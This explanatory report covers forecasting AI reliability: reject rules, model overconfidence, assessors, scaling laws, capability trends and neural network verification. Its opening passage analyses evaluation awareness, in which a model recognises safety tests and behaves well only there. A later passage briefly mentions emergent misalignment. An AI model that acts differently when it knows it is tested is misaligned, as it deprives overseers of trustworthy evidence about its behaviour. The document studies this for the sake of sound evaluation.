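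An agent that recognises tests can greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure, which would normally put its failure rate below 0.1%. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to 1%. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no bound, and adding more of the same kind would not provide one.

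Some recent models generate reasoning text that mentions that the task may be a test. A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised the test, although recognition does not prove that the model would behave worse outside it. Counting such mentions is an incomplete check because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

The methods for finding rare failures may also trigger evaluation awareness, because they concentrate on unusual and dangerous situations, which may look more artificial to a model than ordinary work does. Testers can make the situations more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real tasks, and can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. But for a very rare failure, that comparison again needs a very large number of real tasks, and someone has to notice the failure when it happens.

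## Predicting which tasks a system will get right

Testing a system on thousands of tasks gives its average failure rate, but someone handing it a single task needs to know whether it will get that one right. If they can tell, even a system that often fails can be useful, like the insurer's system that misread only handwriting.

In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, one system does the task and a separate predictor estimates the chance that the result will be valid, which may mean correct, safe or fast enough. The predictor does not have to work out the answer itself. Its estimate depends on the user as well as the task, because a technical summary of a drug trial, for example, may help a doctor but mislead a patient.

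### A measure of unpredictability

In its simplest form, the paper's definition of unpredictability, Q, is:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[ S( p̂(i, s, u), v ) ]

Here i is the task, s is the system and u is the user. The outcome v is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it is not, and p̂(i, s, u) is the predictor's estimate of the chance that v is 1. S is a loss that grows as the forecast gets further from the outcome, and E averages it over the tasks and users in question. F_b is a family of predictors, such as all formulas of a certain type, that fit within a budget b of data, computing power or complexity. The "min" selects the predictor in that family with the lowest average loss.

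S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by giving the true probability. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, with lower values better. Suppose a system succeeds 70% of the time at random. A forecaster who always answers 70% has an expected loss of:

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

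If a system gets a task right 70% of the time, a forecast of 70% has the lowest expected Brier score, 0.21. Forecasts of 50% and 90% would both have an expected score of 0.25. The remaining 0.21 comes from chance in the system itself, so no forecast can remove it. A Brier score of 0.21 can therefore result from perfect forecasts of a system that behaves randomly or poor forecasts of one that behaves consistently.

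The paper's six self-driving systems show why the family and the budget matter. If every trip either succeeds or fails, a forecaster who always answers with their shared average of 62.5% has a loss of about 0.23 for any of them. If the family is simple formulas and the budget is the number of road and weather features a formula may use, one feature is enough for car A, whose failures depend on winding roads, and for car B, whose failures depend on fog. Cars C and D need both features. For E and F, even both are of little help in a simple formula. A more complex formula might still capture a pattern, so whether a car is unpredictable depends on the forecaster's tools as well as on the car.

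### Accepting some tasks and refusing others

The paper also formally defines the validity envelope as the largest set of situations in which the expected success rate is at least ω and the loss of the forecasts is at most σ. A taxi company with car A might choose ω = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, let the car drive on fairly straight roads, and send human drivers to the rest. Without the limit on loss, an overoptimistic predictor could put every mountain road inside the envelope.

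The usual way to apply an envelope is a reject rule. The system handles a task if the forecast is above a threshold, and a person handles it otherwise. Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives 400 tasks a 95% chance of success, 300 tasks 80%, 200 tasks 50% and 100 tasks 10%.

| Lowest forecast accepted | Tasks handled | Accuracy on those tasks | Wrong answers | Right answers lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
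| None | 1,000 | 73% | 270 | 0 |
| 50% | 900 | 80% | 180 | 10 |
| 80% | 700 | 89% | 80 | 110 |
| 95% | 400 | 95% | 20 | 350 |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots a system's accuracy against the share of tasks refused. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses this curve to find the share of tasks a system can accept while keeping its error rate on them below a chosen limit. In the example, the system can accept 90% of tasks if the user tolerates errors on 20% of those accepted, but only 40% if the limit is 10%.

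*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a real case from 2022 in which researchers used GPT-3 models to reformat data. They refused only the tasks whose predicted chance of success was below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers, so accuracy rose from 55.2% to 69.2% while the models handled about 79% of the tasks. About 4% of the refused tasks would have succeeded, so the lowest forecasts were slightly too pessimistic.

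### Forecasts by the system itself

The simplest way to forecast whether a system will get a task right is to ask it. The tests of 15 models described earlier collected confidence ratings after each task, but ratings collected beforehand would be more useful because they could help users avoid failed attempts.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) compared predictions made before and after the work on 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. For each of three models, one agent wrote the code and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the estimating agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change.

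| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, the earlier forecasts separated successes from failures slightly better, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that plausible-looking code draws attention away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The earlier forecast was a 45% chance of success, with a note that the main risk was getting the setting's exact name right. The forecast after the review was 82%, but the code failed.

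Forecasts made during the work were no more informative. Confidence fell over time in 97% of Claude's runs, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of checking whether the code was correct. This reduced the average gap between confidence and success rate from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered the forecasts for good and bad code about equally. The researchers got the gap down to 0.01 just by rescaling the original forecasts. Developers who have past results can correct constant overconfidence this way, but rescaling adds no information about which pieces of code are bad.

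Newer models were still overconfident in October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) describes tests in which models forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting. The average forecast was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points, because forecasts fell less than success rates did.

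A model may also recognise hard tasks without being able to recognise a bad attempt. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports results for small agents in a simulated household. One agent's confidence had a discrimination of 0.88 between different tasks but only 0.65 between good and bad runs of the same task. The number of steps taken so far predicted a run's result better, with a discrimination of 0.75.

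### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can turn a confidence score into a guarantee even if the score is badly calibrated. Suppose an insurer's classifier sorts documents into 20 categories by giving each category a score. The developers take 99 documents that the classifier did not train on and record the score it gives to the correct category of each. They rank these scores from highest to lowest and use the 90th as a cutoff. For each new document, the system outputs every category that scores at or above the cutoff.

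This list will include the correct category at least 90% of the time if the new document comes from the same source as the other 99. The score of its correct category is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90. The insurer might file the document automatically when the list has only one category and let a clerk choose when it has several.

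The guarantee holds only on average over all documents. If 900 of the insurer's 1,000 documents are printed and 100 are handwritten, the lists could include the correct category for every printed document and no handwritten one, and still be right 90% of the time. The guarantee also does not apply separately to documents with a single category on the list, which are the ones the insurer would file without a check. It no longer holds if the mix of documents changes.

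A coding agent doesn't choose from a short list of possible answers, but its developers can test an acceptance threshold directly. They set the threshold, then collect 300 new tasks that pass it and check the results. If all 300 results are correct, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted tasks will fail, as long as future tasks resemble those 300.

### Assessor models

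An assessor is a separate model that predicts from a task's description whether a system will get the task right. Developers train it by running the system on many tasks and marking each result as right or wrong. The GPT-3 researchers used an assessor for their reject rule. Its Brier score for the largest model was 0.125, slightly worse than the 0.096 from the model's own confidence. But they had to run GPT-3 on every task to get its confidence, while the assessor could reject a task without running GPT-3.

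Past results can also improve a model's forecasts about itself. In *RPRA* (2026), small models asked to predict their own performance usually did no better than guessing. They did much better after the researchers gave them a "report card" of their past scores on each type of question.

Assessors that work from a question's wording have had modest results. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 492 combinations of assessor and language model on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Most assessors performed close to chance, and the best had a discrimination of about 0.7. The leading combinations could accept a fair share of questions when the error limit was 20%, but that share dropped sharply at 10% and was almost zero below 5%. Performance was worse on a different set of questions. The best language model in the study answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a stronger model would probably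 have a larger region of acceptable tasks even with an equally weak assessor.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks by what they demand instead of how they are worded. Its 18 scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences, and other sources of difficulty such as length. The language model GPT-4o used written criteria to rate 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or more on each scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

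A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, have demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model got 90.5% right. In the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right. Both sets are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so a single "reasoning score" would hide the difference between them.

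For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on the demand ratings and a measure of how easy each answer was to guess. Its discrimination averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the full text of the questions also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but its discrimination fell more on unfamiliar ones. According to the preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), the fine-tuned assessor took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the one that used demand ratings took 4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

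These figures are better than PredictaBoard's, but the questions also varied more. GPT-4o was right on 98.9% of simple date calculations and 27.2% of a set of chemistry tasks, so an assessor could do well by telling these types of question apart. Discrimination would probably be worse for a company whose tasks are all of one kind. The strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and the best models often succeeded even at the highest level of demand, so the scales need harder questions to show where newer models fail. The scales also do not yet cover robots or images.

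### Forecasts by human users

Most users have no assessor and rely on their own sense of what a system can do. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. In one study, people judged how hard the tasks were, and in another, they judged whether each of the models' answers was correct.

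Human judgements of difficulty predicted the models' errors well, but the models also failed on easy tasks. Some could add 50-digit numbers, yet might get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on tasks of medium and high difficulty. In most of the task types, users could not safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty.

The later models also declined fewer questions. They tended to give a plausible wrong answer where early models had often produced no usable one. People frequently accepted these wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as hard. The models' errors and the checkers' errors were both rare only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to check.

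Pacchiardi and colleagues cite two other studies from 2024 with similar results. In a forecasting game by Nicholas Carlini, people predicted which questions GPT-4 would get right only slightly better than chance. Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that people who had seen a model succeed expected too much of it on other tasks, especially with larger models and when mistakes had serious consequences.

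This evidence is old for the field, and it excludes models that reason step by step or use tools. Most participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues were not experts. Still, the evidence suggests that people have useful information about difficulty but use it poorly. An assessor could take human difficulty ratings as input and weigh them more consistently than users do.

### Should predictability come before performance?

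*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that predictability should have priority over performance. Taken literally, this would favour a system that always fails, because a predictor that always gives it a 0% chance of success has zero loss. The paper acknowledges this and recommends balancing predictability and performance. A validity envelope already does so, since a system that always fails has no tasks inside its envelope.

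A system that refuses every task is predictable but often useless. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts for programming tasks, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of the tasks, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract. The models' decisions made sense given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned close to nothing.

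Whether a weaker but more predictable system is better depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal. Suppose one system gets 50% of tasks right and a perfect predictor identifies them, while another gets 95% right and nobody can tell which. On 1,000 tasks, the first system refuses 500 and makes no errors, while the second refuses none and makes 50 errors. The first is better only if an error is more than ten times as bad as a refusal. That may be true of a system that approves large payments, where a refusal only means that a clerk has to review the request, but it is unlikely to be true of one that suggests film titles.

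The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a reject rule. If an error costs H and a refusal costs R, attempting a task with a chance of success p has an expected cost of (1 − p) × H. The system should therefore attempt the task when:

p > 1 − R/H

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a refusal, the system should attempt only tasks it has at least a 90% chance of getting right. In the example with 1,000 tasks, it would attempt only the 400 safest, for a total penalty of 800 (20 errors and 600 refusals). If the penalty for a refusal is 6, the threshold falls to 40%, and the system should attempt 900 tasks.

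When a refusal does as much harm as an error, the threshold is zero and the system should attempt every task. An automated service that answers emergency calls when every human operator is busy is close to this case. Forecasts could still help it decide which callers should get the next free operator, but for everyone else only better performance would reduce the harm.

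## Predicting what the next system will be able to do

Assessors and confidence scores work only on a system that already exists. Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it, because some abilities, such as finding security flaws in software, call for safeguards that take months to build. They can try to forecast how well the model will predict text, which tasks it will be able to do, and how it will tend to behave, for example whether it will be honest. Forecasts of text prediction have a good record, forecasts of tasks have a mixed one, and there is little evidence that anyone can forecast honesty.

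### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. For example, if a text reads "I really like chocolate", they give the model "I really like" and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The average of these scores over a whole text is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, because e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40.

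A scaling law relates this loss to the computing power used in training:

L = aC^(−b) + c

In the equation L = aC^(−b) + c, L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, aC^(−b), is the reducible error. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute (2²⁰).

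To make a forecast, developers train several small models in the same way, fit a, b and c to their losses, and put the compute planned for the large model into the formula. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI left the hardest problems out of this forecast, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones.

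The fitted constants apply only to one way of training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model trained three years later needs about 1/23 of the compute. Much of the gain comes from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on the public datasets and designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. A developer who changes the data therefore has to fit the curve again.

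### The dispute over emergent abilities

A model's abilities can improve suddenly even when its loss falls smoothly. If one wrong step spoils a 20-step task, a model with 90% accuracy per step succeeds 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, GPT-3 models scored near zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

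Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often came from the scoring. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for partly correct answers. When the researchers instead counted the wrong symbols in GPT-3's sums, the improvement was gradual. They also found that small models got some answers right on larger tests. In the 20-step example, a model with 70% accuracy per step succeeds 0.08% of the time, so it has a 92% chance of failing every problem in a 100-problem test.

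Partial-credit scoring explains the jump, but the jump still matters, because someone who needs a sum can't use one with only most of the digits right. Forecasters can use this explanation only if they can find the smoothly improving quantity beforehand. Even then, small errors in forecasting that quantity become large errors in the predicted success rate. If a task requires 20 correct steps, a forecast of 95% accuracy per step implies a 36% success rate, but the actual rate will be 23% if the accuracy is 93%, or 54% if it is 97%.

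Training data can also make abilities seem to appear suddenly. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) compared 53 models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Those trained after November 2023 scored 19 percentage points higher than older ones on school mathematics for the same compute, and 7 points higher on a broad set of exam questions. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on each type of question, both gaps shrank to half a point. This extra training made the scores of large models predictable from those of much smaller ones.

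### Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores

An early attempt, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, plotted GPT-3's benchmark scores against loss. Scores in most categories rose at similar rates and in roughly straight lines, but arithmetic was one of the exceptions.

Owen (2024) tested forecasts of benchmark scores in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* by fitting curves to smaller models' results and checking them against models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a hard set of BIG-Bench tasks and 18 points for individual tasks. The combined score's error was smaller because errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. The error on individual tasks matters more for safeguards, which usually concern one dangerous ability rather than a model's average score.

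A forecast of what a model can do at release can also become too low later, because people can improve the model after its initial training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reviews techniques for doing this, such as connecting a model to a web browser, changing its prompts, or generating several answers and choosing the best. A developer would have to forecast these improvements as well.

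### OpenAI's record of falling loss

Developers rarely publish their models' losses, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare and use in shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

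Loss did not fall steadily. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A scaling law with fixed constants would not have predicted this, because if compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible error falls by the same percentage each year and the absolute falls get smaller.

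gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once, with much more compute available. On this account the steep fall is partly a backlog and need not continue. The difference is large. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, but at the earlier rate it would take almost three years.

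Some of the change could also come from the measurement. OpenAI used a small set of its own code, and newer models train more on code. Researcher Toby Ord therefore suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this unlikely. Newer models also divide text into different tokens, which could distort the comparison. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token can change even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well.

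Loss is also hard to translate into particular abilities. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but that forecast will be hard to score because almost any major advance could count.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI has built models with similar losses and very different abilities. The table gives scores for three pairs of models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI makes by combining many benchmarks into one scale. The blog *Don't Worry About the Vase* describes the first and last pairs as similar in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes GPT-4o and o3 the same way.

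| Models with similar loss | Index scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126 and 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025) | 129 and 147 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 138 and 159 | 21 |

Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and is not reflected in the loss. This also helps explain the reception of GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people found the model disappointing and took it as support for reports that scaling was dead. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than GPT-4, but o3-mini, a small reasoning model released a month earlier, already had a higher index score.

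In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast ability grows when loss stays the same. He used 19 reasoning models with public weights to fit a formula that predicts a model's index score from its loss and release date. For a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but only among the models used to fit it. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

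### Claude Fable 5.2 and the index trend

A simpler way to forecast ability is to extend the trend in the index itself. According to Epoch AI, the highest score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026, so the trend implied a score of about 168 by early November. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave the new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174.

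The gap of about 6 points equals roughly five months of progress at the old rate. It is probably more than noise, because Epoch AI's 90% range for Claude Fable 5 was about 3 points either way. By the end of November, Ivanov was citing an Epoch AI estimate of 16.6 points a year for the overall trend.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at each company separately and found that each one's rate of improvement had roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same switch to large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but later, in which case its scores should now follow a steeper straight line. If AI is instead speeding up its own development, the scores should curve upwards. One model above the trend is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

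The choice of test also matters. Epoch AI found no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, possibly because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. A high index score also doesn't guarantee success at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the organisation's standard for its employees.

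### How forecasters did

People can combine such trends with their own judgement. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The forecasters included AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
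|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
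| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about the two tests than most other forecasters. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

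Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. If a model's odds of solving a problem double every three months, a score that rises from 2% to 4% in the first three months will reach about 91% after another two years, whereas a straight line would give 20%.

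These misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than five independent misses would be. Most of them depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so they are closer to one wrong guess than to five. Forecasters who now assume that progress will always beat expectations could overestimate it.

### Honesty and other dispositions

Scaling laws for loss do little to predict a model's dispositions, which are what it tends to do with its abilities, such as admit a mistake or obey an instruction to stop. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that trains Anthropic's models to be honest and harmless.

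Extrapolating from model size can wrongly predict whether a system will get better or worse. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that the largest models were generally the least truthful when asked about common misconceptions. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected even larger models to be worse. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then reported that GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often after training on people's ratings. This improvement came from a new training method, which a trend fitted to the older models could not have taken into account.

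Small models may also not show a problem that appears in larger ones. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, found emergent misalignment consistently only in very large open models. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes dispositions hard to measure even in a finished model. Forecasters therefore have fewer reliable past results to extrapolate from than they do for mathematics or programming, where someone can check the answers.

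### Preparing safeguards before release

Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss is suitable for setting limits because a developer can forecast before a training run whether the model will cross them.

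The weakness of a limit on loss is that ability can grow while loss stays the same. If Ivanov's result holds for the leading models, such a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

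Developers can allow for errors in forecasting dangerous abilities by starting work on safeguards early. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the index trend implies that the model needing it is a year away, a surprise as large as Claude Fable 5.2's would bring that model forward by five months, to seven months away. The developer should therefore start within a month. Developers can then test the model at intermediate stages of training to see whether a particular ability is arriving earlier than forecast.

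Developers have a harder time planning an early start on dispositions, because they have no comparable trend for predicting when a model will become less honest. They have to test the finished model and repeat the tests after every later round of training. Limits on what the model can access, and people or programs to check its work, need to be ready before those results come in.

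## Mathematical guarantees and fallbacks

Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs nobody has thought of, so some researchers try to prove that a neural network is safe. Others accept that it will sometimes fail and add simpler equipment to limit the harm.

### How a verifier works

Network verification starts with a property, which pairs a set of inputs with a condition on the output. For example, a property might require a network to keep classifying a photograph as a stop sign if no colour value changes by more than 2 steps. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set, or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

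A simple example is a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. Both are ReLUs, a common type that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. One computes a = max(0, x), the other b = max(0, −x), and the network outputs a + b. The property to check is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier first bounds each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound doesn't prove the property, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which no x can cause. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is 0 or more, b is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and the output is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the proof is complete. If the property had been that the output never exceeds 0.9, the verifier could have found the counterexample x = 1.

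Each neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) cases. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. The leading verifiers bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a single number. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two bounds cancels x and shows, without any splits, that the output is at most 1.

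### Results of the 2026 competition

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same set of problems and comparable hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks varied widely in size.

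| Network | Adjustable numbers | Task |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Classify sentences sent to a chatbot |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Classify small photographs |
| CIFAR-100 networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Classify small photographs into 100 classes |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | Classify large photographs |

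The winner's 94% is weak evidence about networks as large as VGGNet-16, which accounted for only 18 of the problems. Some of those problems allowed changes to just one pixel.

Verifiers also prove far fewer pictures safe than appear safe in tests with known attacks. One network trained to be easy to verify classified 57.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 35.49% of the pictures, α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 8 steps per colour value could make the network wrong. The record on RobustBench, which tests networks with attacks instead of proofs, is 73.71%. Some of the gap may come from undiscovered attacks. The rest comes from the accuracy a network loses when it is made simple enough to verify, and from proofs that the verifier could not finish in time.

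A verifier can also have bugs. One program in the competition gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers analyse the network as if it used exact numbers, when it actually runs on rounded ones. The organisers want each verifier to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

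### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But a method that quickly settled every verification problem would also quickly solve a large class of other problems, including 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list, such as "p or q or r", is met.

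A 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and the condition "p or q or r" becomes a neuron that computes:

max(0, 1 − p − q − r)

Each condition neuron outputs 1 if all three of its variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. Two more neurons for each variable can add a penalty unless the input is exactly 0 or 1. The 3-SAT problem then has a solution if and only if some input makes all the condition neurons and penalties zero. The competition includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in a similar way, so that the organisers know the right answers in advance.

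Until October 2026, researchers could argue from the Exponential Time Hypothesis that the hardest verification problems must take exponential time. This is the conjecture that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI's AI then refuted it with an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by a Claude model. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

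These algorithms don't make verification practical. For a million variables, exp(n/√log n) has about 117,000 digits, compared with about 301,000 for 2ⁿ. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Verification is still NP-complete, so a fast method for every network would be a major breakthrough in computer science. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and α,β-CROWN's results show that many particular problems are manageable.

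### Proofs about language models

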